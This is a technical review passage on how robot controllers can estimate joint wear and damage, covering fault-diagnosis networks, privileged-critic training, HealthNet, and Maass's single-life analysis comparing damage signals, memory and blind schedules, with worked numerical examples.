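b_new(D) ∝ P(reading | D) × b_shifted(D)

Suppose one lifting arm in ten is worn, and a worn arm overshoots its target on 60 per cent of lifts while a fresh one does so on 20 per cent. An overshoot is three times as likely on a worn arm, so seeing one triples the odds of wear from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. A second overshoot raises the probability to 50 per cent and a third to 75 per cent.

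This calculation treats the overshoots as independent. If one unusually heavy box caused all three, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the controller becomes too confident.

Readings that do not depend on D cannot update the belief about D, which becomes less precise as the arm works. Suppose the arm's wear resistance κ could be either 1 or 0.5. Work that brings D to 0.1 if κ is 1 brings it to 0.2 if κ is 0.5. After four times as much work, the two possible values are 0.4 and 0.8, so the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.4.

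Computing exact beliefs is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous readings, so researchers train neural networks to produce a summary instead. A *recurrent network* updates a list of numbers with every new reading. An *encoder* of recent history takes in only a fixed number of the most recent readings and actions, all at once.

### Diagnosing damage from movement

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019) used a recurrent network to diagnose damage in two simulated walking robots. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which has learned gates that control what it keeps and discards. They ran a healthy and a damaged robot from the same starting state and gave the network the difference between their sensor readings. The damage was jammed joints and missing lower limbs on one or two legs,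 which gives 33 possible conditions for the four-legged robot and 73 for the six-legged one.

With 50 steps of readings and the largest training set, the network identified the condition correctly in 96.8 per cent of cases for the four-legged robot and 87.6 per cent for the six-legged one. With only ten steps, accuracy fell to 84.3 and 47.8 per cent. Without the healthy robot, it fell less, to 92.8 and 82.2 per cent with 50 steps. A policy that received the diagnosis earned 60.7 per cent more reward for forward movement on the four-legged robot, and 31.5 per cent more on the six-legged one, than a policy trained on the same damage without the diagnosis.

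The control program runs the diagnosis only when the reward drops below a threshold. This works for a missing limb, which slows the robot at once, but a gearbox can lose most of its service life before the arm delivers fewer boxes.

Pham's group trained a simulated Franka arm with seven joints to open a drawer while one joint was failing. They argue that the robot must infer the state of its joints from its observations and actions, but their policy has no memory and receives only the current joint angles and speeds and the drawer's position and movement. The arm still opened the drawer in 96 per cent of runs with a permanently broken joint, compared with 98 per cent without a fault. Success fell to 82 per cent when the joint did not work during the first half of the test.

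A robot can work around some faults without diagnosing them. For example, a dead joint's angle is part of the current observation, so the policy can adjust how it moves the other joints.

### Training with the simulator's damage record

In simulation, an estimator can learn from the true values of the quantities it estimates. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) describe two common ways to use such privileged information. In *teacher-student* training, a teacher policy learns the task with access to all the simulator's data, and a student policy then learns to imitate it using only the robot's sensors. In *asymmetric actor-critic* training, only the critic receives the extra data.

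Imitation can fail when the student's readings don't reveal wear. Suppose the teacher lifts at full speed with a fresh arm and at 40 per cent of full speed with a worn one, but the two arms give the student identical readings. If nine arms in ten are fresh, a student that minimises its squared error lifts at 94 per cent with both. The teacher is also given D, so it has no reason to make test movements, and the student has none to copy.

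With a privileged critic, the policy learns from rewards instead of copying a better-informed teacher. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) gives the true condition of a set of thrusters to its critic but not to the policy. According to the paper, the critic's predictions make the policy's training signal less noisy. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that the critic's extra data need not be the complete state. For the lifting arm, the simulated stress at the root of a gear tooth might be enough.

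Gravina's group gives the policy and the critic separate encoders. The policy's encoder summarises the robot's recent readings, while the critic's summarises privileged data, including which joints have failed. During training, a penalty on the squared difference between the two summaries teaches the policy's encoder to reproduce the critic's summary. The group tested the method on a 68 kg four-legged robot, on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground in the real world.

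This method may miss slow wear, because the critic's encoder learns to keep information that helps predict reward. A motor that loses power changes the reward within a few steps, but one more worn gear tooth changes almost nothing within an episode. Including that wear in the encoder's summary would therefore barely improve the prediction.

Researchers can train the estimator on explicit damage labels. The estimator in *FT-WBC* (2026) reads five steps of leg data and outputs a fault probability for each of 12 leg joints. Its early outputs are little better than guesses, so the policy uses the true labels instead for the first 3,000 training iterations.

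### HealthNet: estimating the strength of each joint

Zhang and colleagues estimate each joint's health h, the fraction of a command that it can still carry out, and not just whether it has failed. Their estimator, HealthNet, receives the last ten observations and actions and the present observation as one long list. A feed-forward network reduces the list to a set of features, and a sigmoid converts these into a health estimate between 0 and 1 for every joint. Training minimises the average squared error over the J joints:

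L = (1/J) Σ (ĥ_j − h_j)²

Here ĥ_j is the estimated health of joint j and h_j is its true health. HealthNet and the policy learn together from the same simulated runs. The policy receives only the estimates, even during training, so it learns to work despite their errors.

An invented example shows why the estimator needs several steps. Suppose the policy commands a torque u and gravity opposes it with an unknown torque G. The estimator can work out the net torque, hu − G, from the joint's acceleration. If a command of 10 N m produces a net 3 N m, the joint could have h = 0.6 with G = 3, or it could be healthy (h = 1) with G = 7. If a command of 20 N m then produces a net 9 N m, only h = 0.6 and G = 3 fit both readings. Without any command, the estimator could work out G from the joint's movement, but not h.

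The group compared HealthNet with a policy trained only on healthy robots and one trained on degraded robots without a health estimate. The table gives results for eight of the 11 tasks, averaged over three training runs. Results are total rewards per episode for the walking robots and success rates for the Panda arm.

| Task | Trained on healthy robots | Trained on degraded robots | With HealthNet |
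|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs), walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Panda arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda arm, opening a cabinet drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Panda arm, picking up objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

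The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 250 per cent over the policy that had never encountered a weak joint. The policy trained on degraded robots is a fairer baseline, and HealthNet's reward was higher than that policy's by 209 per cent for Cassie on flat ground, 98 per cent for the Go2 on flat ground and 21 per cent for the walking Walker. The arm more than doubled its success rate at stacking cubes, although it failed in 73 per cent of attempts.

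Each Go2 and Cassie task covers 1,840 combinations of weakened joints, so the results do not depend on a few favourable cases. However, each method has only three trained policies, and the results table does not show how much their results vary.

HealthNet also discards the uncertainty that a belief would include. If the recent readings fit health values of 0.3 and 0.7 equally well, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5. The policy cannot distinguish this case from one where the joint's health is certainly 0.5. If it could, it might first test the joint with a small movement.

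### Wear that leaves the movement unchanged

HealthNet works because the simulator defines poor health as a weaker response to commands. But fatigue can damage a joint without weakening its response. A cracked gear tooth, for example, may transmit the full torque until it breaks, so by the simulator's definition a health estimate of 1 would be correct just before the failure.

Training the network to predict D instead would not solve the problem, because if all values of D produce the same readings, the network can only predict their average.

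Adding up past loads is not enough either when κ is unknown. The controller also needs a reading that responds to wear early enough for it to change how it works. Maass examines how much wear must happen before such a reading is available.

### One body for a whole working life

Maass calls his *single-life setting* "epoch one". The controller gets one body and one environment at deployment, keeps both for the body's whole working life, and cannot start again with a new body. Its parameters are set in training and don't change after deployment, but it can remember readings and act on them.

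The designer may train the controller on many simulated bodies beforehand. This teaches it what bodies are usually like, but not which one it will get. In Maass's main example, a floor layer's knee, the controller receives a noisy signal that rises with both load and wear, but no measurement of the tissue itself. It may also detect that its output is falling.

Maass argues that such a controller can learn its own κ only by using up the integrity that this knowledge would have protected. The argument starts from his wear equation, M(t+1) = M(t) − d(t)/κ, where M is the remaining integrity. If S is the sum of all d(t) so far, repeated subtraction gives M(t) = M(0) − S/κ. For two bodies that start with equal integrity and do the same work, the difference is

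M₁(t) − M₂(t) = S (1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁)

Before any work, S is zero and the two bodies are identical. The gap between them then grows only approximately in proportion to the wear, because d also depends on M and so can differ between the bodies as they wear.

### The cost of telling two bodies apart

A noisy reading can separate the bodies once the gap is large enough compared with the noise σ. For a statistical test, Maass gives the condition

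S ≥ (z_α + z_β) σ / |1/κ₁ − 1/κ₂|

The z values come from the normal distribution. A 5 per cent one-sided error rate gives z_α = 1.645, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference gives z_β = 0.842. With σ = 0.10, the numerator is 0.249.

For κ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the bottom is |1 − 2| = 1, so S has to reach about 0.25. The stronger body loses a quarter of its integrity and the weaker one loses half. More similar bodies cost more to separate:

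| κ of the two bodies | Integrity lost by the stronger | Integrity lost by the weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.24 |

In the last row, the weaker body would have to lose more integrity than it has, so it fails before the test can identify it. The middle row is the most typical case, because a κ of 0.67 is one standard deviation below the median in Maass's simulated population.

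A controller can adjust its behaviour before a test is conclusive. Suppose it assigns equal probability to κ = 1 and κ = 0.5. At S = 0.10, less than half the wear that a conclusive test requires, a reading exactly at the level expected of the weaker body raises that body's probability from 50 to 62 per cent. This may justify somewhat gentler work.

The calculation also treats the noise as an error of 0.10 in M itself. In Maass's simulation, the noise is instead about 10 per cent of the signal, which can rise steeply with wear. A steeper signal makes a given amount of wear easier to detect, so the table's values illustrate the formula but are not exact for the simulated knee.

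### Averaging many readings

Maass's condition doesn't include the number of readings, although more readings reduce the integrity a body must lose before the controller can tell two values of κ apart. If the controller takes 25 independent readings at the same level of wear, the noise in their average is 0.10/√25 = 0.02. The stronger body then loses 0.05 of its integrity instead of 0.25 before the controller can tell κ = 1 from κ = 0.5, and 0.20 instead of 0.99 before it can tell κ = 1 from κ = 0.8.

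The simulated floor layer's controller cannot average readings this quickly, because it gets only one a year and the knee keeps wearing in between. Early readings are also less useful, since the two bodies have barely begun to differ. If the gap between them grows evenly over 20 yearly readings, it has to reach 0.093 by the last one, whereas 0.056 would be enough if all 20 readings were taken at the end. An industrial robot can take thousands of readings a day, so waiting for data is much less of a problem.

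Averaging removes only errors that vary from one reading to the next. If all readings share a fifth of the noise variance, for example because the load sensor is badly calibrated, averaging more readings cannot reduce the noise below 0.045. Separating κ = 1 from κ = 0.5 would then take at least 0.11.

Maass's simulation contains a large error of this kind, because each body has its own fixed sensitivity. A body one standard deviation from the median gives readings about 45 per cent too high or 31 per cent too low. A single high reading could therefore come from a worn body or a sensitive one, and repeating it would not show which. But a controller that stores its first readings can divide later ones by them, which cancels the fixed sensitivity. Dividing also adds the noise in the first readings, so the method works best when the controller averages several of them, taken before much wear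 has occurred.

Averaging therefore weakens the bound considerably but does not remove it. Without wear, the gap is zero, and even a perfect sensor that responds only to wear would give the same reading for both bodies.

### How much the simulated readings reveal

Maass also measured how well a regression could predict κ in 3,000 simulated bodies aged 20 to 40. R² is the share of the variation in κ that the prediction explains, and an R² of 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average. The last column gives the corresponding reduction in typical error compared with that guess.

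| Input to the regression | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's full observation | At most 0.04 | At most 2% |
| The signal without individual sensitivity or noise | 0.63 at age 20, 0.75 at 40 | 39–50% |
| The state of the tissue | 0.87–0.97 | 64–83% |

The controller's observation contains almost no information about κ, but by age 20, four years into the simulated career, the underlying signal contains a good deal. The obstacle therefore depends on sensor quality, and the paper acknowledges that a finer sensor would make estimation possible, although halving the noise from 0.10 to 0.05 was not enough.

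The paper bases the noise and the differences in sensitivity on studies of pressure-pain thresholds in people. In an earlier version of the simulation, the signal had neither, and κ could be estimated from it with an R² of about 0.7. Maass treated this as a defect and added both. That is reasonable for a knee, but a robot's sensors can be far more precise, and engineers can calibrate them. With noise of 0.01, even a single reading could separate κ = 1 from κ = 0.5 after the stronger body had lost only 0.025 of its integrity.

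The low R² also does not rule out that a better use of memory would work. The controller observes summaries of the signal over the past five years, such as its rate of change, but not every reading since the start of the career. A recurrent estimator trained on the whole series could compare late readings with early ones and might recover more of κ. A regression on the full series would test this directly.

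A controller that never learns κ can still estimate its present wear. Maass notes that his result concerns the hidden trait, not the current state. An arm whose signal has risen sharply can start lifting more gently without first determining whether its gears are soft or simply old. It needs κ to plan further ahead, for example to work out how many heavy lifts it can safely make this year.

### What other machines can teach

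Engineers can run other gearboxes of the same model until they fail, which adds no wear to the arm in use. The results let them estimate how much damage each type of lift does on average and how much κ varies. They can use these estimates to design a *blind schedule*, a plan fixed before deployment that uses no readings from the body.

Such a schedule has to allow for weak gearboxes. If κ varies as much as in Maass's simulated population, the weakest tenth of gearboxes have less than 60 per cent of the median wear resistance. A schedule that prevents failure in nine out of ten arms would therefore retire the median gearbox with 40 per cent of its life unused.

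A small model in Maass's appendix shows how the value of a schedule depends on differences between machines. A machine works for up to 100 steps. Each step of heavy work gives a reward of 1, and each step of light work gives 0.75. Heavy work is harmless until a hidden time, after which each heavy step uses up one unit of a damage budget of 10. If every machine reaches the hidden time at step 50, a schedule that switches to light work at step 60 gains as much as a signal that reveals the hidden time. If the hidden times are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best schedule switches at step 10 and achieves only 64 per cent of that gain.

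Population knowledge can still be more useful than an individual signal. In the floor-layer simulation, the best schedule fitted to other bodies gave longer careers than the damage signal did. A controller could also combine the two by using the population's distribution of κ as a prior and updating it with its own readings.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes ShieldPPO, a method in which agents record catastrophic actions in a shared table. Once one agent has taken such an action in a certain state, the table prevents all of them from repeating it in that state. The method assumes that an agent can recognise a catastrophic action when it happens, and that the same actions are catastrophic for every agent.

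Neither assumption fits gradual wear. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards to find the action that made an accident unavoidable, even if it came many steps earlier, but wear builds up over many actions. Banning a lift would also restrict strong arms that could make it safely for years.

Data from other machines are most useful when they help to predict an individual machine's κ before it starts work. Maass's bound does not apply to a measurement that reveals κ directly, such as a hardness test on a new gear. Knowing the production batch could also help to predict κ. If differences between batches explain 60 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of κ, engineers could test several gearboxes from a batch to destruction and estimate that batch's typical κ. With the spread from Maass's simulation, the weakest tenth within a batch would have less than about 72 per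 cent of the batch's median wear resistance, compared with 60 per cent in the whole population. A schedule designed for that batch could leave 28 per cent of the median gearbox's life unused, instead of 40 per cent.

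## When a damage signal extends a machine's working life

Maass's single-life study also tests how much a noisy damage signal can extend a machine's working life when the controller never learns its own wear resistance. It defines the *felt cost* of an activity as the level of the signal while the body performs it.

### Choosing work by its remembered cost

At the start of each period, the controller divides its time among the available activities:

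maximise Σ a(j) y(j) subject to Σ a(j) c(j) ≤ τ

Here a(j) is the share of time spent on activity j, y(j) is the activity's expected output, and c(j) is the felt cost the controller has stored for it. The shares add up to 1, and the average felt cost must stay under the ceiling τ. The controller treats c(j) as 0 for any activity with no stored cost.

Suppose the lifting arm has three possible jobs and its average felt cost must not exceed 0.38. Loading a high shelf earns 100 points a month at a felt cost of 0.6, loading a low shelf earns 90 points at a felt cost of 0.5, and sorting parcels earns 60 points at a felt cost of 0.1. Once the arm has readings for all three, its best mix is 56 per cent high shelf and 44 per cent sorting, which earns about 82 points a month at an average felt cost of 0.38.

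Maass's simulated floor layer chooses among eight activities once a year. Laying floors on the knees has the highest output, 100 on the paper's scale, followed by carpet laying at 90. The ceiling is about 1.5 times the signal that the usual mix of work produces in a fresh knee, so the rule changes nothing at first. As cartilage wears, the same work produces a stronger signal. The worker starts to avoid the more damaging activities once the signal from the usual mix exceeds the ceiling, though this may never happen with a very resistant knee.

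### Why forgetting leads back to the harmful work

The signal is *load-gated*, meaning it appears only while the body performs the harmful activity. When the arm stops loading the high shelf, its readings no longer show the damage from that job. The arm needs *retention*, a damage record that remains after the activity stops.

Suppose the arm can do only one job each month and starts without any readings. Its choices then depend on how much it remembers:

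| Month | No memory | Last month's reading only | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High shelf | High shelf | High shelf |
| 2 | High shelf | Low shelf | Low shelf |
| 3 | High shelf | High shelf | Sorting |
| 4 | High shelf | Low shelf | Sorting |

Without memory, the arm assigns no damage penalty to any job when it chooses, so it always takes the one with the highest reward. With one month of memory, it leaves the high shelf for the low shelf, which has the highest reward among the jobs it has no reading for. This reduces the penalty by only 0.1, although sorting would reduce it by 0.5. A month later, the arm has lost its reading for the high shelf and returns to that job.

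The floor layer behaved similarly. With no memory, the signal extended none of 1,000 simulated careers. With only the latest reading, the average worker left the trade at age 56.2 instead of 55.2, and returned to heavy work 6.6 times after leaving it. With lasting memory, the average worker continued to age 59.6 and never returned to heavy work. In the last five years of work, the gentlest activities took up 36 per cent of the day with lasting memory, compared with 1 per cent with only the latest reading.

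It is uncertain exactly how much memory adds, because the worker with only the latest reading often has several equally good plans. Depending on how the program breaks these ties, the signal alone adds 0.5 to 1.0 years and memory adds another 3.4 to 3.9 years.

The result also depends on the assumption that untried work carries no penalty. Maass tested this by giving the worker a starting estimate of the penalty for each activity. Memory accounted for 76 per cent of the gain with no estimates and 60 per cent with the true felt penalties for a fresh knee, but it contributed nothing by the time the estimates were 50 per cent too high. A robot's designer usually knows roughly how much torque each job requires, so slightly pessimistic starting estimates might replace much of the memory.

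### Three conditions for the signal to pay

A damage signal is useful only if it leads to better decisions. According to Maass, this requires a threat that is unpredictable for the individual machine, easy to avoid and seriously harmful if ignored.

He derives these conditions from a small model of sudden incidents. Heavy work has a risk p of an incident at each step, which rises to p⁺ after the first incident. Light work keeps the risk at p but earns c less per step, and each incident costs L. After the first incident, switching to light work pays if

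c < (p⁺ − p) L

Suppose the monthly risk of an incident rises from 1 to 14 per cent, and each incident loses the machine 50 points. If switching to light work brings the risk back to 1 per cent, it avoids an expected loss of 6.5 points a month. The switch is therefore worthwhile if light work earns 5 points a month less than heavy work, but not if it earns 10 points less. With a difference of 5 points and 60 months left, a machine that switches permanently gains 90 points, while one that forgets the incident and returns to heavy work after a month gains 1.5.

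A damage signal adds nothing if the load alone determines when a machine will fail, because a designer can calculate that time in advance. The signal is also of little use if there is nothing left to gain from keeping the machine in service. In an early version of Maass's rover simulation, every policy completed all the mission's milestones by month 79 of 960, so surviving longer earned almost no extra reward.

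The paper proves that the signal has no value in this model if any one of the three conditions fails, but not that it always has value when all three hold. The paper is also inconsistent about where Maass checked the conditions. According to one passage, he checked them in every simulated world. According to others, he verified them only in the fleet, and the floor layer fails the third condition for a single body.

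Gradual wear requires a different calculation because there is no first incident to react to. Suppose two jobs each earn 1 point a month. Half the arms last 100 months on job A and 50 on job B, and the other half last 50 months on A and 100 on B. A fixed plan to do only A earns 75 points on average. With a clear signal, an arm can try A for a month and switch to B if the reading is high, which earns 100 points if the arm lasts longer on A and 99 if it lasts longer on B. The signal therefore adds 24.5 points on average. If every arm lasted longer on A, the fixed plan would already earn 100 points and the signal would add nothing.

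### Four simulated worlds

Maass compared four ways of working on the same simulated bodies. "Blind caution" means doing gentler work from the first day without reading the signal. The results are ages for the floor layer and months of service for the machines.

| World | What ends the working life | Lives | No signal or plan | Blind caution | Present signal only | Signal with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
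| Floor layer | Output below half the healthy level over three years | 2,000 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Care robot that lifts patients | Loss of its certificate | 500 | 51.5 | 167.5 | 323.3 | 289.2 |
| Rover | Loss of its mission | 500 | 120.1 | 301.3 | 315.9 | About 318 |
| Fleet with hidden defects | Third incident | 5,000 | 74.9 | About 86 | About 76 | At least 100 |

Among the floor layers, 69.3 per cent worked longer with the signal and memory, and the rest reached the retirement age of 65 either way. Average career output rose from 33.7 to 36.1, although it fell for 23 per cent of the workers. Blind caution gave longer careers than the signal and memory but a lower average output of 34.4. If a work rule also caps the time spent kneeling, the signal shortens the average career.

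The care robot benefited most from the signal, but adding memory shortened its working life by 34 months. The robot measures wear in its motors and has data on how much each activity loads each motor, so it can estimate the wear from activities it has never tried. Memory made it even more cautious, raising the share of its gentlest activity from 24 to 44 per cent, which the paper describes as overprotection. The robot has to meet a minimum output, so it can presumably lose its certificate by working too gently, even with its joints in better condition.

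Maass included the rover as a case where the signal should add little, because the rover's wear follows directly from its load. Blind caution provided 181.2 of the 195.8 months that the rover gained with the present signal. In 87 per cent of lives, the order in which the actuators wore was settled in the first month, so later readings gave no new information about which actuator to spare.

In the fleet, each machine has a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous. The first incident raises the risk 14-fold. A machine that records its first incident can avoid that kind of work permanently. Working cautiously across all eight kinds reduces output without identifying the dangerous one.

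The fleet also provides the clearest result for policies trained with PPO. In the median of 18 training runs, the full system lost 15 per cent of its machines, compared with 55 per cent without the signal and 53 per cent without memory. Maass took the 14-fold increase from field data on hard disks. Those data suggest that only 2 to 9 per cent of units ever show a defect, but he gave one to every machine. When 9 per cent of the simulated machines were defective, the full system lost 61 per cent of the defective ones, compared with 76 per cent without the signal.

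The memory result also depends on the training method. With cross-entropy search, another way of optimising a policy, the version without memory lost no machines. Its observations included its previous action, so it could keep a record of a safe choice by repeating it. When Maass removed the previous action from the observations, it still lost none, probably because a load-gated signal also carries information about what the machine has just been doing. A robot may therefore need some way to retain information, but not a separate memory module.

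### Registered predictions that failed

Maass recorded 72 predictions and pass marks before running the experiments. Several failed, and the paper reports them:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The trained fleet loses fewer than 15 per cent of its machines | 38 per cent with PPO's usual bonus for random exploration, 15.4 per cent without it |
| The signal adds at least two years to trained floor layers' careers without lowering output | It added 0.65 years and lowered output by 0.54 |
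| This gain at least doubles if training takes place in a world with milder wear | It rose to 0.81 years |
| In a knee that can tear suddenly, removing all memory of past signals shortens trained careers | They lengthened from 46.3 to 46.9 years |
| Workers with the signal have fewer repeat knee tears | They had no fewer, and the rate per year of work was unchanged |

Maass suspects that removing the memory helped because the policy had fewer inputs to learn from. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The last result counts less against the signal, because the workers with the signal stayed in the trade 12 to 16 years longer and so had more time to be injured.

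The small gain for trained floor layers matters most. Maass had written beforehand that a failure here would suggest the 4.4-year gain came from his hand-written decision rule. After the failure, he argued that this conclusion does not follow, because the two experiments use different baselines.

### What a blind schedule already achieves

The 4.4-year difference is between a worker who uses the signal and memory and one who has neither, and no plan for sparing the knee. The 0.65-year difference comes from an ablation that compares trained policies with and without the signal. Both policies train on many simulated bodies and can learn when workers usually need to slow down. The policy without the signal therefore still has a learned schedule for slowing down, and the ablation measures only what the signal adds to that schedule.

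The small model from the previous section, in which heavy work becomes harmful at a hidden time, isolates this effect. Maass kept the average hidden time at step 50 and varied how much it differed between machines:

| Range of hidden times | Best fixed time to switch | Gain from the signal over no plan | Gain from the signal over the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50 | 60 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
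| 40 to 60 | 50 | 28.3 | 0.8 |
| 30 to 70 | 40 | 28.2 | 3.3 |
| 15 to 85 | 25 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 10 | 27.7 | 9.9 |

In the first row, a machine without a plan earns 60 points from 60 heavy steps before it fails, and the signal lets it earn another 30 from 40 steps of light work. The best schedule also earns 90 points, so the signal adds nothing for a machine that already follows it. In the last row, the best schedule earns 77.5 points, about 18 more than no plan, and the signal adds another 9.9.

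The two measures differ by the share χ of the gain that the best schedule achieves without the signal:

gain over the best schedule = (1 − χ) × gain over no plan

The floor layer's best schedule gave longer careers than the signal did. It assigned every activity a fixed penalty, twice the penalty felt in a fresh knee, and never updated it. Workers with this schedule continued to age 61.6, a gain of 6.4 years. A version with smaller fixed penalties matched the working life of the signal with memory and produced slightly more, 37.0 compared with 36.1. According to the main text, nothing in its results table beats the signal with memory on both measures, but the table omits this version.

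The formula then predicts careers 1.8 years shorter with the signal than with the best schedule. This negative value means that Maass's decision rule uses the signal poorly compared with a good schedule, not that the signal is harmful. A policy that can read the signal can also ignore it, so the best such policy can never do worse than the best schedule.

The trained policies also fell short of the best schedule, reaching 59.9 with the signal and 59.2 without it. The 0.65-year difference may therefore partly reflect incomplete training. A policy that starts from the best schedule and adjusts it using the signal would be a better test, but the paper does not include one.

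The evidence for the signal is stronger in the other two worlds where it gave large gains. The care robot served 156 months longer with the present signal than with blind caution. That figure may overstate the benefit, because Maass tested only one cautious plan for the robot, whereas he searched two families of schedules for the floor layer. In the fleet, the blind plan he tested did no better than spreading the work evenly, so the signal's gain does not depend on which of these baselines is used.

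### Which baseline is fair

Maass argues for comparing with no plan because someone entering a trade has only one body and does not know which work will wear it least. A schedule fitted to thousands of other bodies contains knowledge that this person lacks. The argument also applies to a prototype robot with no service history. For such a machine, an ablation could make a useful sensor seem worthless only because the trained policy had already learned a schedule.

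But the worker with the signal also relies on outside knowledge. The rule includes the expected output of every activity, and Maass set its ceiling using published measurements of the contact stress at which cartilage damage begins. A designer who trains the controller on many simulated bodies, as the single-life setting allows, can also include a blind schedule at no extra cost, while a sensor costs money and can fail.

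Research on factory machines offers an independent comparison. Drent, Drent and Arts (2023), in *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems*, model machines that generate more revenue but wear faster at higher production rates, with maintenance at planned times. Their adaptive policy uses direct observations of wear. It slows production when a machine is close to failure and speeds it up when maintenance is near and the machine is still in good condition. They compare this policy with the best fixed production rate, which already accounts for the average wear rate.

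Across 3,750 combinations of settings, the adaptive policy earned on average 50 per cent more profit than the fixed rate, with a standard deviation of 202 percentage points. The policy can always choose the fixed rate, so it can never do worse, and a few very large gains must account for much of the average. In one set of tests, the gain fell from more than 180 per cent to less than 30 per cent as the machines became more durable, and it approaches zero when machines almost never fail before maintenance. The fixed rate may be too weak a baseline, since a plan that changed the rate at set times, without using the damage signal, could sometimes beat it.

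Fixed plans are also common in industry. According to *Robust Condition-Based Operations & Maintenance* (2023), operations and maintenance decisions still mostly follow periodic schedules that ignore the equipment's condition. *Risk or Replace* (2026) tests its method for replacing worn parts more strictly, using real degradation data and comparing the method with an earlier policy that also learns from each part's readings.

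The best blind schedule is the fairer baseline for an engineer deciding whether to install a sensor, because the engineer could use that schedule instead. The floor-layer experiment does not show that the sensor is worth installing by that standard. The gain over no plan is still worth reporting for machines too new or unusual to have a good schedule.

### How protection experiments go wrong

An appendix to Maass's paper lists faults that he found in his own experiments. Four of them had produced convincing but false evidence that protection does not pay. These are the ones most likely to occur in other studies:

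| Fault | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The machines had no minimum output | Working gently cost nothing, so blind caution beat the signal | Confirm that the minimum can affect the policy's choices |
| The rover's minimum counted scientific measurements, although its mission was to travel | A parked rover met the minimum but reached no milestones | Base the minimum on the machine's main task |
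| The simulation ended too soon | 91 per cent of care robots with the signal were still working, compared with 4 per cent without it, so the measured effect was about ten times too small | Compare how many lives in each group reach the end |
| Training rewarded average output per step | A short career cost nothing, and every reduced version beat the full system | Include the length of service in the objective |
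| The knee was too durable | All 120 test bodies worked to 65 under every policy | Confirm that wear can end a career |
| The policy could observe the state of the tissue | Telling it the true wear resistance did not help, because it could already infer it | Test whether the hidden value improves the policy |

Maass also recommends reporting how often a protective rule acts compared with how often the situation that should trigger it occurs. If a rule hardly ever acts, we can learn little about the signal from the rule's failure to help.

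In the paper's fleet simulation, all the machines with the signal and memory were still working when the run ended at 100 months, so their gain of 25 months is a lower limit. Maass acknowledges this and extended the simulation to 720 months. Every machine without the signal then failed, after an average of 108 months, while none with the memory did.

The appendix also states that no correction made the measured effect smaller, but it reports that a rerun with properly recorded code reduced the floor layer's gain from 5.1 to 4.4 years. Another rerun reduced the share of fleet machines lost without the signal from 57 to 51 per cent, yet the results table still gives the old figure. Maass describes a script that compares every printed number with its source file, but a number can match a file from an outdated run.

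To avoid tuning the simulation towards a desired result, Maass chose the severity of knee wear by comparing it with records of Swedish construction workers. In those records, 18.5 per cent left work on a disability pension, and 2.1 per cent of these left before the age of 40. In the setting he chose, 43.5 per cent of simulated workers with the signal and memory lost their trade, 7.6 per cent of them before 40. A milder setting came closer to the overall rate, at 9.9 per cent, but had no exits before 40. Comparison with outside records is a good safeguard, but here it left a lot of room for choice, and the choice affected the result. In the milder setting, the signal added only 1.5 years and reduced output.

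Checking how often a rule acts is also useful for Li and colleagues' motion planner, which left the weakest joint with 4.1 per cent more remaining life than an ordinary planner did. Their formula divides each joint's movement by the joint's remaining life and adds the result to the path length. With the published settings, this raises the total by only 0.1 per cent for a new joint, and by about 5 per cent even for a joint with a tenth of its life left.

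The new planner also measures path length differently. It adds up the movements of all the joints, while the ordinary planner uses the straight-line distance between joint positions. If the published formula matches the code, this difference or random variation between paths could explain much of the gain for new joints. Running the new planner with the wear term set to zero would separate these effects. Testing a fixed plan that spreads movement evenly across the joints would then show whether updating their remaining life adds anything.

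## Whether learned signals hold under new loads

Once its controller is trained, a robot may have to handle heavier boxes, run faster cycles or use different tools. A damage signal *generalises* if it still protects the robot under these new conditions without further training. The two studies by Maass and his colleagues provide little evidence that their signals generalise. Most of the other evidence comes from research on falling robots, aircraft engines and material fatigue.

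### What a valid test withholds

A valid test uses loads, tasks or bodies that the designers did not use in sensor design or policy training. If they evolved the sensor array, they have to keep the test conditions out of the evolutionary search as well as the reinforcement learning. They also have to set alarm thresholds and penalty weights before the test, because a designer who adjusts a threshold after seeing the results at a new load has used the test as training data.

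For the lifting arm, the designers might train with lifts of 80 to 120 N m and test at 150 N m. Training at 80 and 120 N m and testing at 100 N m would be easier, because the signal would only have to interpolate between the training loads.

The test needs four scores: the true damage from the simulator's record, the share of harmful actions that got no warning, the share of harmless actions that set off a false alarm, and the task output. Any one score can be misleading on its own. For example, an arm that handles no boxes does no damage, and a signal stuck at its maximum warns of every harmful action.

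Every lift does some damage, so the designers must also choose a threshold for harmful damage, such as the damage budget per lift. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lifts at the new load exceed this budget. If the signal flags 60 of them and 90 of the other 900, it misses 40 per cent of the harmful lifts and gives false alarms on 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

These scores are easier to interpret alongside two others. The score of a sensor retrained at the new load shows how much performance the original sensor lost, and the score of a blind schedule designed for the old loads shows whether the signal is still useful.

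### When damage grows faster than the signal

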